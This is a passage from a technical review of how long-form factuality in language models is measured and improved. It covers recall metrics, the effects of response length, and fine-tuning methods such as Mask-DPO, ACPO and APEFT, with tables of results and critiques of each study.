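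Chen and colleagues instead report S beside precision, which shows the tradeoff between Qwen and QwQ as nine more supported claims for a loss of 17 points of precision. When one model has the higher S and the other has the higher precision, the two numbers do not produce a ranking, and the reader has to decide how much an additional fact is worth. S also rises with any true claim, however trivial or irrelevant. Still, a reader can use both numbers to calculate an approximate F1@K for any K, but cannot recover either of them from an F1@K alone.

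K can also be set separately for each question. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) does this for 22,066 questions about British government services, such as benefits, taxes and immigration. A language model wrote the questions and expected answers from pages on the government's website. K is the number of facts in the expected answer, and a claim counts as supported only if that answer supports it. A question with a short expected answer therefore has a small K, and other models' answers do not affect it.

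Because recall stops rising once an answer has K supported claims, Majithia and colleagues also report how many more claims each answer makes than the expected answer. When models answered without seeing examples, Claude-4.5-Haiku had the highest average F1@K, 0.87, and made 16.6 extra claims per answer. Llama-3.3-70B came second with 0.85 and 6.7 extra claims. A ranking by F1@K alone would not show this difference in length, which matters to someone trying to find out whether they qualify for a benefit.

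These scores are hard to explain if only the expected answer's facts count. Half of Claude's answers scored 0.92 or more, which requires a precision of at least 86%. If an expected answer contains 15 facts and Claude makes 32 claims, about 27 claims must pass the check. Either the checker, a small Llama model, accepted claims that the expected answer did not support, or it often matched several claims to the same fact. The second explanation is more likely because Majithia and colleagues found only minor differences between human and automatic judgments in a sample of 100 outputs.

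In F1@K, S counts every supported claim, even when several claims state the same fact. An answer can therefore reach full recall by repeating half of the expected facts and omitting the rest, and choosing a better K would not fix this.

### Recall against a list of important facts

A count of claims cannot detect an important omission. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that says she was excluded from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. Every claim in it may be true, and a few more details about her childhood could bring the count to K.

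Jafari and colleagues measure recall against a list of facts that a good answer should include. They build the list in four steps:

1. A search retrieves documents relevant to the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact.
2. A language model extracts short factual statements from the documents, one passage at a time.
3. A program groups statements that are nearly the same and keeps one from each group.
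4. A language model rates each remaining fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic).

They convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine the two into a weight:

$$w_k=\alpha\,\frac{r_k-1}{4}+\beta\,\frac{s_k-1}{4}$$

Here r_k and s_k are the relevance and salience ratings of fact k, and α and β set how much each rating matters. The list can include all the facts, a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones, or only those above a threshold. Another model call checks whether the answer states or clearly implies each fact. Weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of the list.

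For a biography of Marie Curie, the list might include her two Nobel Prizes (rated 5 and 5), her birth in Warsaw (4 and 3) and her cycling honeymoon (2 and 1). With α and β both at 1, the weights are 2, 1.25 and 0.25. A biography that mentions only the prizes has an unweighted recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 57%. Repeating the prizes in different words would not raise either figure, because each fact on the list counts once.

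Jafari and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact questions and 200 prompts from LongForm, a dataset of writing tasks generated from web documents. The table gives precision and unweighted recall.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% / 5.0% | 35.9% / 30.3% | 22.7% / 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.0% / 9.9% | 34.4% / 31.8% | 27.7% / 8.5% |
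| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% / 3.0% | 36.5% / 34.7% | 20.1% / 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% / 4.8% | 35.5% / 37.9% | 20.7% / 6.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% / 9.1% | 38.6% / 42.6% | 33.4% / 7.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 14.1% / 10.9% | 28.6% / 44.4% | 24.5% / 8.3% |

Models are much better at precision than at recall on the biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models have higher recall than precision. The paper's conclusion that models are much better at precision therefore doesn't hold on every dataset. The comparison also depends on how many documents the search retrieves. More documents can support more of a model's claims, which raises precision, but they also add facts to the list, which makes full recall harder to reach.

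The results are more useful for showing when additional length helps. On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38, but Gemini's recall was less than two points higher and its precision was ten points lower. F1@K would have counted every additional supported claim towards recall, up to K, whether or not it covered an important fact.

When Jafari and colleagues restricted the list to the top fact or the top five, models also covered it better than they covered the whole list. If the ratings are sound, this is reassuring, because much of what the models omit is less important. But the ratings come from a language model, and the study does not compare them with human ones. The relevance and salience ratings also overlap more than their definitions suggest, because the prompt describes salience as importance to answering the question, which is close to relevance.

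The list may be skewed because the extraction prompt instructs the model to choose facts that offer "new insights or something unusual" and to avoid general statements. A biography that covers the basics of someone's life may score poorly because it leaves out unusual facts. The LongFact lists are also short, with 7.4 facts on average, so missing one fact lowers unweighted recall by about 13 points.

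Jafari and colleagues' precision figures are low partly because their method checks claims only against documents retrieved for the question as a whole, whereas VeriScore searches for evidence for each claim. The documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the claims that failed their check. Using VeriScore, Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 60.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on LongFact and 25.9% on biographies, compared with Jafari and colleagues' 35.9% and 8.0%. The LongFact samples differ, but the biography prompts come from the same set of 183 people.

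Importance-aware recall drops the assumption that every answer needs K claims, but it assumes that the search finds the right documents, that they contain what a reader needs, and that a model can judge which facts matter. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing or conflicting evidence can distort the list of facts, and that errors at each automatic step can carry over into the score. Someone still has to decide how long the list should be. Other researchers measure coverage with a rubric for each question, but they also have to decide what a complete answer contains.

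## GPT-4o asked for 100 to 500 words

Comparing models that write answers of different lengths does not show how much of a difference in precision comes from length. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the model and the subjects fixed and varied only the requested length. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for texts of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words on each subject. The subjects were the 183 people from the FActScore biography prompts and 140 other entities, such as the Hendra virus, the Palace of Versailles and the Boston Tea Party. Every prompt also asked for a detailed text with only accurate information.

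Zhao and colleagues built a checker called BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation) to score the texts. GPT-3.5 splits each text into claims, and a Llama model compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a claim, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone and turns it into a Google query. A model then compares the claim with the top five search results. This second check confirms true claims that the Wikipedia page leaves out. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, who is named in Wikipedia's article on the film but not in its article on Flaherty.

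Three annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from 18 biographies, and Zhao and colleagues compared each checker's verdicts with the annotators' majority verdicts.

| Checker | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

BAFE still disagrees with people on about one claim in nine. These mistakes would not affect a comparison between lengths if they were equally common at every length, but the reported agreement is not broken down by length.

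On biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. On the other entities, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The second drop is smaller in percentage points, but the share of unsupported claims rose by more than half in both cases, from 5.5% to 9.5% and from 1.9% to 3.1%.

### Whether early errors cause later ones

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes of the decline, all on biographies. The first was error propagation, in which a false statement leads the model to write more false statements that fit it. They marked each supported claim 0 and each unsupported claim 1, and calculated how strongly the marks of claims k places apart are related:

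$$r_k=\frac{e_1e_{1+k}+e_2e_{2+k}+\dots+e_{N-k}\,e_N}{e_1^2+e_2^2+\dots+e_N^2}$$

Here N is the number of claims in an answer, and e_t is the mark of claim t minus the average mark in that answer. The value was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims (k = 1) and close to zero for claims further apart. For neighbouring claims, GPT-3.5 Turbo had about the same value and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.18.

If a tenth of all claims are wrong, a value of 0.1 means that a claim is wrong about 19% of the time after an error and 9% of the time after a correct claim. The risk roughly doubles after an error, but only for the next claim. Part of this link may come from the splitter, because neighbouring claims often repeat a detail, so one wrong year can produce two unsupported claims in a row.

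In a second test, the researchers falsified the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from both the original and the falsified version.

| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The false openings did not make the rest of the text less accurate, but the planted errors were deliberately small, such as a wrong date or place. One opening moved the radio host Mike Trivisonno from Cleveland to Cincinnati, and GPT-4o then described his show in Cleveland without mentioning the contradiction. It also left out his birth date, which it had got wrong when continuing from the true opening. Zhao and colleagues suggest that omissions like this explain the slightly higher precision after a false opening.

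A model may find it harder to recover from its own mistakes on subjects it knows little about. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) replaced the first error that three models made in answers about obscure subjects. The number of later errors fell by half, even when the replacement was also false. Models also sometimes repeat errors later in a conversation. In *HalluHard* (2026), GPT-5 repeated 5% of the incorrect references from its first answer, and GPT-5.2 repeated 20%. The evidence against error propagation is therefore good for GPT-4o's biographies but does not cover every kind of answer.

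### Long context and running out of facts

A model chooses each word based on all the text so far, which might get harder as the text grows. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections and scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in about 200 words. The first section covered either early life or personal life and varied in length. As the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section went from 92.50% to 92.26%. With personal life first, it went from 92.49% after about 150 words to 92.79% after 450. The length of the preceding text makes no real difference in this range, but the test does not cover answers that run to thousands of words.

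The remaining explanation is that a model states its most reliable facts first and has to use less certain ones as the text gets longer. Zhao and colleagues call this facts exhaustion. They asked for one 400-word text on a person's early life and another on the same person's career. For comparison, they asked for two 400-word texts that covered both topics, in either order, with about 200 words on each. All the texts were the same length, but the single-topic ones had to cover their topic in twice as much depth.

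| Topics | One topic per text | Two topics per text |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% |

Covering two topics instead of one raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points for every pair of topics tested. This is the best evidence in the study because it separates the depth of an answer from its length. However, it does not show whether the model ran out of facts or the sources used to check it did. There may be little on record about a minor actor's childhood, for example, in which case BAFE marks a claim about it as unsupported even if it is true. Zhao and colleagues also note that they could not observe the model's knowledge directly.

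The longer texts also contain more filler. GPT-4o's 300-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru ends with several sentences praising his integrity and lasting influence. VeriScore is designed to skip claims like these, but BAFE checks them, so some of the measured decline may come from vague praise rather than false facts.

One of the paper's examples fits the explanation poorly. The 200-word biography of Kakru says he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, and Zhao and colleagues present this as an incorrect detail introduced by the extra length. But the 100-word version already said his term began in February 2010, so the longer version changed this detail rather than adding it. The year of his appointment to another court also changes, from 1997 in the three shortest versions to 1994 at 400 words and 2000 at 500.

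### What a model gains by stopping early

Suppose that claims are spread evenly over the words, and that the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography. The accuracy q of the last 400 words then follows from

$$5\times 0.905 = 0.945 + 4q,\qquad q = 0.895$$

The last 400 words are about 89.5% accurate, so a model could gain 4 points of precision by stopping after the first 100, without having learned anything. The same calculation gives 89.9% for the second hundred words and 89.4% for the last three hundred. Accuracy drops after the opening and then stays almost level, which matches the precision of 97% for first sentences and 91% for the rest. GPT-4o seems to start with the facts it is most likely to get right and to run out of them very early.

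Stopping early could explain many of the gains of three or four points that researchers report, but probably not much larger ones. Tian and colleagues' Llama-2, tuned on FActScore, made 6.3 fewer claims per biography than Llama-2-Chat, and its precision was almost 15 points higher. If leaving claims out had produced that whole gain, the omitted claims would have been just 30% accurate.

A fair comparison uses answers with the same number of claims. Researchers can request the same length from the model before and after training, although the trained model may then make fewer claims in the same number of words. They can also collect answers of several lengths and plot precision against the number of claims. If training only made the model stop sooner, its results will fall on the original model's curve, at lower claim counts. If training made it more accurate, its curve will be higher. An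 easier check is to cut the original model's answers to the trained model's number of claims and score the remaining claims. Like Min and colleagues, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) recommends also reporting claim counts and refusals, with scores that account for the relevance of claims.

Some researchers adjust for length statistically, which can reverse a ranking. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a model used fixed passages to answer 50 questions in one sentence, at a neutral length or in detail. Before adjustment, the one-sentence answers were the most faithful to the passages. After the researchers removed the part of the score that answer length predicted, the detailed answers scored highest at 0.824, followed by the neutral ones at 0.791 and the one-sentence ones at 0.714. But the instruction largely determined the length, so their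 effects are hard to separate afterwards. Matching lengths in advance avoids this problem.

Length can also raise scores when a metric rewards coverage. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared concise, default and detailed answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max to 406 clinical scenarios. Both models scored higher with longer answers, which have more chances to meet checklist criteria.

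### Evidence from other models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 100-to-500-word experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Zhao and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-4o alone, mostly on well-documented subjects, and their design requires a model that follows length instructions closely. Newer models may have more reliable facts to draw on, in which case the decline would start later or be smaller.

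Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of length. Zhao and colleagues cite two studies, by Min and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues (2024), that found more errors in later parts of answers, and a third, by Wei and colleagues, that found lower precision in longer answers. Zhou and colleagues (2024), however, studied models that describe images and found that longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), by contrast, reports that three such models mentioned objects that were not in the picture more often as their descriptions got longer, and attributes this to context more than to length itself.

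Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 600 topics. They asked each model five questions per topic, both one at a time and all in one prompt. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth. Facts exhaustion cannot explain this, because the prompt determined which facts the model had to give. The later questions may have been harder, since a language model wrote all five from a Wikipedia article and may have begun with the main points. Still, almost all the models did better when they answered the questions separately, so combining them seems to reduce accuracy somewhat.

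Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that after three wrong answers in a row, accuracy on the next question was 24%, compared with a baseline of 45%. They interpret this as earlier errors leading to later ones, which conflicts with the weak effect in GPT-4o's biographies. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, and a run of wrong answers often means the model knows little about the topic. The autocorrelation formula removes most of the effect of unfamiliar topics by subtracting each answer's own error rate, which may account for much of the disagreement.

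The pattern is less regular across models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) collected facts about 200 entities from nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision, 86%, but its recall of 17% was the lowest among the models from GPT-5.1 onwards. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had slightly lower precision and much higher recall. Jafari and colleagues found a trade-off between length and precision only in the wordiest of their six models. Models differ in factual knowledge as well as in how much they write, so neither result isolates the effect of length.

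### Stating only what the model is confident of

A model can also shorten its answers selectively, by leaving out doubtful claims wherever they occur. *Only Say What You Know* introduces a way to train reasoning models to do this, called Calibration-Aware Generation. The researchers prepare the training examples in three steps:

1. The model answers a question, and VeriScore calculates the share of supported claims in each step of its reasoning.
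2. A program labels a step reliable if this share reaches a threshold and unreliable if it does not.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps, without adding anything new.

The model then learns to produce the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. After training, it labels its own reasoning steps without a search engine. Smaller models also have a second stage in which a larger trained model from the same family corrects their word probabilities as they generate text.

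The table gives averages over five benchmarks before and after training, and includes both stages for the two smaller models. The last column is the change in the length of the final answer.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1@K | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% → 65.0% | 75.0% → 73.1% | 60.6 → 66.1 | −56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 69.7% | 79.4% → 76.8% | 65.6 → 70.6 | −63% |
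| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% | 67.5 → 73.1 | −61% |

Precision rose by almost ten points, and recall fell by less than three even though the answers were less than half as long. The new answers may contain more claims per word. Recall also gives no credit for true claims beyond the first K, and the original answers may have contained many of those. The researchers compared answers at the length each model produced and did not test how the original models would have scored if they had stopped sooner.

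Some evidence suggests that the models select claims and do not merely write less. Their reliability labels matched VeriScore's verdicts better than the judgements of untrained models of the same size did. Changing unreliable labels to reliable ones made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. The labels therefore affect what goes into the answer, but only a comparison at equal length would show how much of the ten points comes from better selection.

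"Reliable" is also a weak standard here. The researchers justify the threshold with a simple model in which a true statement gains u₁ and a false one costs u₂. Including a statement that is true with probability p is worthwhile if

$$p\,u_1-(1-p)\,u_2\ge 0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\ge\frac{u_2}{u_1+u_2}$$

Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best results. At 0.4, a false statement subtracts only two-thirds as much as a true one adds, and a step can count as reliable even when more than half of its claims lack support. Such a low threshold probably works because, below K, adding claims raises F1@K whenever their accuracy is more than half the current score, or about 37% for the trained Qwen3-14B. A developer of a medical assistant would probably want a much higher threshold and accept shorter answers.

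Refusing whole questions worked far worse than leaving out individual claims. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain lowered its average F1@K from 65.6 to 30.2, because a refusal contains no supported claims. Retrieval helped most. On biographies, Calibration-Aware Generation raised Qwen3-14B's F1@K from 43.5 to 54.7, while the untrained model reached 87.6 with retrieved documents.

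## Models trained on biographies and tested on other questions

Tian and colleagues tested FactTune on new people and medical conditions, but with the same types of prompt as in training. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model trained to write more accurate biographies also answers other questions more accurately. They used the chat models Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024).

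The researchers made preference pairs by FactTune's method, scoring each model's own biographies of famous people with FActScore, which gave 2,730 pairs for Llama-2 and 2,777 for Llama-3. They then trained each model on its own pairs in five separate runs, each with a different preference-tuning method. Two of the methods were DPO and KTO. The other three are variations on DPO:

- RSO uses a loss that falls to zero once the better answer is far enough ahead of the worse one.
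- IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, to avoid overfitting to the pairs.
- CPO works without the frozen copy of the starting model and adds a term for imitating the better answer.

The in-domain test was 44 new biographies. The first out-of-domain test was 100 open-ended prompts from the FAVA dataset, such as a request to explain the company Hypermarcas. The second was 986 questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). The third was 946 short factual questions, such as which languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

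### Gains on biographies and losses on short answers

The table shows the results for Llama-3, measured by factual precision on biographies and FAVA and by accuracy on the two short-answer sets.

| Training | Biographies | FAVA | False premises | Short facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| DPO | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| CPO | 91.3% | 71.4% | 59.9% | 67.2% | 72.5% |
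| RSO | 89.8% | 70.9% | 47.3% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| KTO | 86.2% | 69.2% | 65.9% | 74.0% | 73.8% |
| IPO | 82.8% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 56.2% | 73.2% |

DPO, CPO and RSO raised scores on biographies by 3 to 6 points, while KTO and IPO did not raise them. On FAVA, the changes ranged from a 1-point loss to a 3-point gain. DPO reduced the share of unsupported claims by 41% on biographies and by 10% on FAVA. The total number of claims stayed at about 39 per biography and 39 to 40 per FAVA answer, so shorter answers do not explain these gains.

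Yuan and colleagues report a largest drop in performance of 8.47%. This is how far Llama-3's average over all four test sets fell, from 78.18% to 69.71%, when they trained it with RSO. On false premises alone, the same model lost almost 36 points.

Llama-2 gave different results. It gained 1 to 7 points on biographies and 1 to 4 on FAVA, depending on the method. Its accuracy on false premises started at only 23.0% and rose with all five methods, to between 34.5% and 44.0%. This raised its average over the four sets by 4 to 5 points. Short factual questions were the only set on which both models did worse with every method. Llama-2 lost 0.7 to 7.2 points there.

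Unfamiliar subjects are probably not the reason. A short question about Mila Kunis is closer in subject to a set of celebrity biographies than a FAVA question about Hypermarcas is, yet the models lost accuracy on the short questions and mostly gained a little on FAVA.

### Too little change or the wrong change

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor results outside biographies. The first, under-alignment, is that training barely changes how the model answers other kinds of question. The second, over-alignment, is that the model learns features of the preferred biographies that are unrelated to accuracy and applies them elsewhere. For example, it might learn to write vague praise and then fail to name Einstein's contributions. Under-alignment calls for a stronger training signal, while over-alignment calls for a cleaner one.

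To decide between them, the researchers measured how much training had changed the models' choice of tokens (words or parts of words):

1. The trained model writes an answer.
2. At each position, the untrained model receives the prompt and the answer so far, and ranks the possible next tokens by probability.
3. The researchers compare the rank of the trained model's token in the two models' lists. If it ranks first for the trained model and fourth for the untrained one, the difference is 3.
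4. They count a token as shifted if the difference is greater than zero.

The researchers ran the test on Llama-2's answers to the biography and FAVA prompts, found that shifted tokens were about a third as common on FAVA as on biographies, and concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

This explanation is reasonable for FAVA. With DPO, Llama-2 gained 5.2 points on biographies and 2.0 on FAVA, and the ratio of these gains is fairly close to the ratio of the shifted tokens. Training seems to have had a similar but weaker effect on FAVA answers.

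But under-alignment does not explain why accuracy fell on short answers. A model that answers as it did before keeps the same accuracy, whereas Llama-3 trained with RSO must have gone from right to wrong on about 350 of the 986 false-premise questions. The token test did not cover Llama-3 or either short-answer set. Even if it had found few shifted tokens there, that would not rule out a drop in accuracy, because changing one token can be enough to replace the right name with a wrong one.

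Two other results fit over-alignment better. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of training pairs, Llama-2's accuracy on short facts fell sharply, while its scores on biographies and FAVA soon levelled off. If the problem had been that training changed the model too little, more training should not have made the short answers worse.

Llama-2's two short-answer scores also showed a trade-off. The methods that raised its accuracy on false premises the most generally lowered its accuracy on short facts the most. KTO scored highest on false premises (44.0%) and lowest on short facts (60.9%), while CPO scored lowest on false premises (34.5%) and highest on short facts (67.4%). Training could have made the model quicker to dispute any question, which would help when the premise is false but hurt when the question is valid. Confirming this would require reading the answers and counting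 the objections to valid questions.

### Preference pairs from half-known facts

Yuan and colleagues saw the problem as under-alignment, so they tried to strengthen the training signal. Their method, Atomic Preference Enhanced Factuality Tuning (APEFT), adds preference pairs that each concern a single fact, because a preference between two whole biographies does not identify which fact is wrong.

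ChatGPT splits the biographies in the existing pairs into atomic facts. The model being trained then judges each fact true or false many times, with some randomness in its replies. A fact counts as known if all the judgements are correct and unknown if none are. APEFT uses only the facts in between. For example, if the model judges "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" true seven times out of ten, the true-or-false question becomes a training prompt, with "true" as the better answer and "false" as the worse one. The researchers made 2,063 such pairs for each model and mixed them with the biography pairs.

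The next table gives averages over the five training methods, calculated from the published results.

| Test set | Llama-2, untrained | Biography pairs | With single-fact pairs | Llama-3, untrained | Biography pairs | With single-fact pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1% | 86.5% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 88.4% | 87.7% |
| FAVA | 60.4% | 62.5% | 64.9% | 69.1% | 70.4% | 67.7% |
| False premises | 23.0% | 37.5% | 35.9% | 82.9% | 63.0% | 84.7% |
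| Short facts | 68.1% | 64.6% | 68.2% | 74.3% | 67.7% | 76.6% |
| Average | 58.4% | 62.8% | 64.2% | 78.2% | 72.4% | 79.2% |

Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 3.45% but do not state the baseline. Judging by their table, the gain is 3.4 points over the untrained models and 4.1 over models trained on biography pairs alone. For Llama-3, most of the improvement from adding single-fact pairs only made up for the losses from training on biography pairs. Compared with before any training, its average was only 1 point higher, and its precision on FAVA was lower.

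The format of the new pairs may account for much of the improvement. Judging whether a statement is true is similar to spotting a false premise, and the replies are short. A further comparison supports this explanation. The researchers replaced the single-fact pairs with trivia questions about the same famous people, again choosing facts that the model half knew. With trivia pairs, Llama-3 averaged 80.2% on short facts, better than with single-fact pairs, but only 54.8% on false premises. Each kind of pair helped most on the test it resembled. APEFT may therefore have made the training data more like the short-answer tests, without helping the model carry over more of what it learned from biographies.

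The results table gives both Llama models exactly the same biography score and claim counts for IPO with trivia pairs, so one of these entries is probably a copying error.

### Later tests between kinds of long answer

Three studies from 2025 report that accuracy gains carried over from one kind of long answer to another. The studies differ in their training methods and in how much shorter the answers became.

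In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed DPO so that it ignores the sentences that would teach the wrong lesson. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of everything in the better answer, including its mistakes, and lowers the probability of true sentences in the worse one. Mask-DPO minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{i\in C_w}d_i-\sum_{j\in F_l}d_j\Big]\Big)$$

where d_i is the logarithm of the ratio of sentence i's new probability to its old one, C_w is the set of correct sentences in the better answer, and F_l is the set of false sentences in the worse answer. In ordinary DPO, both sums run over all the sentences. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8,046 questions from a dataset called ANAH, which asks about individual topics (one question is "What is a hei-tiki?"). A separate model, ANAH-v2, labelled each sentence true or false. The out-of-domain test was the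 183 biography prompts from FActScore.

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) introduced Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization (ACPO), which needs no reference source. The model writes 30 answers to a question, and a program groups sentences with similar meanings. Each sentence with a match adds a point to its answer's score, and each sentence without one subtracts a point. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on 2,097 LongFact questions, then tested them on other LongFact questions and on biographies.

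*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained models to imitate answers instead of training them on preferences between answers. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote answers about people, the plots of books and films, or medical terms. The researchers removed doubtful claims from these answers, trained each model on what remained of its own answers on one subject, and tested it on the other two. The figures below are for the version in which a classifier used the model's internal activity to identify doubtful claims.

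| Model and method | Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mask-DPO | ANAH questions | Biographies | 30.3% → 39.4% | 48.4 → 27.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ACPO | LongFact | Biographies | 55.3% → 58.0% | 61.1 → 68.0 |
| Phi-3-mini, ACPO | LongFact | Biographies | 42.9% → 51.8% | 85.3 → 67.1 |
| Mistral-7B, imitation | Biographies | Plots | 13.6% → 59.7% | 10.0 → 10.0 |
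| Mistral-7B, imitation | Biographies | Medical terms | 34.6% → 53.6% | 66.4 → 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, imitation | Biographies | Plots | 47.4% → 53.2% | 21.1 → 12.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, imitation | Biographies | Medical terms | 33.2% → 49.2% | 68.3 → 28.2 |

All of these prompts call for long answers, so the results are comparable to those on FAVA, but they do not show whether the same training would harm short answers.

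Llama-3 with ACPO shows the clearest transfer, since it made more claims per biography and was still slightly more accurate. Phi-3 gained more but also wrote less. To test whether shorter answers could explain such gains, the researchers trained Phi-3 simply to prefer the shortest of its answers. Its biographies shrank to about 11 claims, but their precision stayed at 42.8%. The researchers also made the better and worse answers in the training pairs nearly equal in length, and most of the improvement on biographies remained (50.5% for Phi-3 and 58.2% for Llama-3). Neither check compares biographies of equal length before and after training, but together they make it unlikely that length alone produced the gains.

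Gu and colleagues did not control for length. Mask-DPO reduced false claims per biography from 31.6 to 15.2, but it also reduced true claims from 16.8 to 12.2. Calculated from these averages, training raises F1@K if K is below 27 and lowers it if K is above 27. Tuning the same model with FactTune's method gave 38.0% precision, almost the same as Mask-DPO, with 15.9 true claims per biography.

The Mistral and Llama-2 results are harder to interpret. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* equalised the length of the training answers within each subject but not across subjects, and most of the answers became much shorter. In a control experiment, the researchers removed claims at random from the biographies used to train Mistral. Its precision on new biographies rose from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half of the gain it made when the classifier chose the claims. The researchers did not run this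 control for the tests across subjects.

After training on plots, Mistral declined to write 44.5% of the biographies, which also makes its results on them harder to interpret. Mistral's gain on plots after training on biographies is more convincing, because the model made as many claims as before and declined only 2.5% of the prompts. Its starting precision was unusually low, though, and Llama-2 gained only 6 points on the same test. After training on medical terms, Llama-2 was slightly less accurate on plots than before.

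### More topics or more questions

Gu and colleagues also studied which training data helps a model most with unfamiliar topics. Their full training set had 2,682 topics with three questions each. They reduced it either by removing topics or by asking fewer questions about each.

| Share of the questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 65.0% | 69.0% |
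| Two thirds | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| All | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Covering more topics with the same number of questions improved results by 4 points with a third of the data and by 1.5 points with two thirds. The test used 177 ANAH questions on topics outside the training set, so it shows that topic variety helps within one kind of question but does not measure transfer to other kinds.

The size of these scores is also uncertain, because ANAH-v2 both selected the training pairs and graded the test answers. By its count, full training raised the share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 77.5%. On the same questions, FActScore rose from 19.4% to 25.6%. The two checkers count different units, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the FActScore gain is far smaller.

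Gu and colleagues also split the training topics into two halves by how close they were to the test topics in Llama's internal representations. Training on the nearer half gave 73.4% and on the farther half 68.9%, while two random halves differed by only 0.6 points. When they measured closeness with another model's representations, the difference was less than 1 point. They suggest that a model confuses topics it represents as similar, and that correcting one also helps with the others. This could explain why transfer weakens as questions become less like the training data, but the experiment varied only the topic and used the same checker as before.

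Yuan and colleagues noted that factuality training might also harm mathematics, coding or safety, but left this for future work. Gu and colleagues tested mathematics and coding. After training with Mask-DPO, Llama's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.7% to 47.7%, and its scores on two coding tests fell by 1 to 2 points. Its scores rose by 1 point on simpler word problems and by 5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

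## Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts and the loss of earlier abilities

Llama's lower mathematics score after Mask-DPO may be a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities or knowledge during further training. This can happen even when every statement in the training data is true.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, to answer short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". Before training, they measured how reliably the model could already answer each question. They asked every question with ten different sets of worked examples and, for each set, recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next word and 16 more generated with some randomness.

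| Category | The model's answers before training | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples are ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

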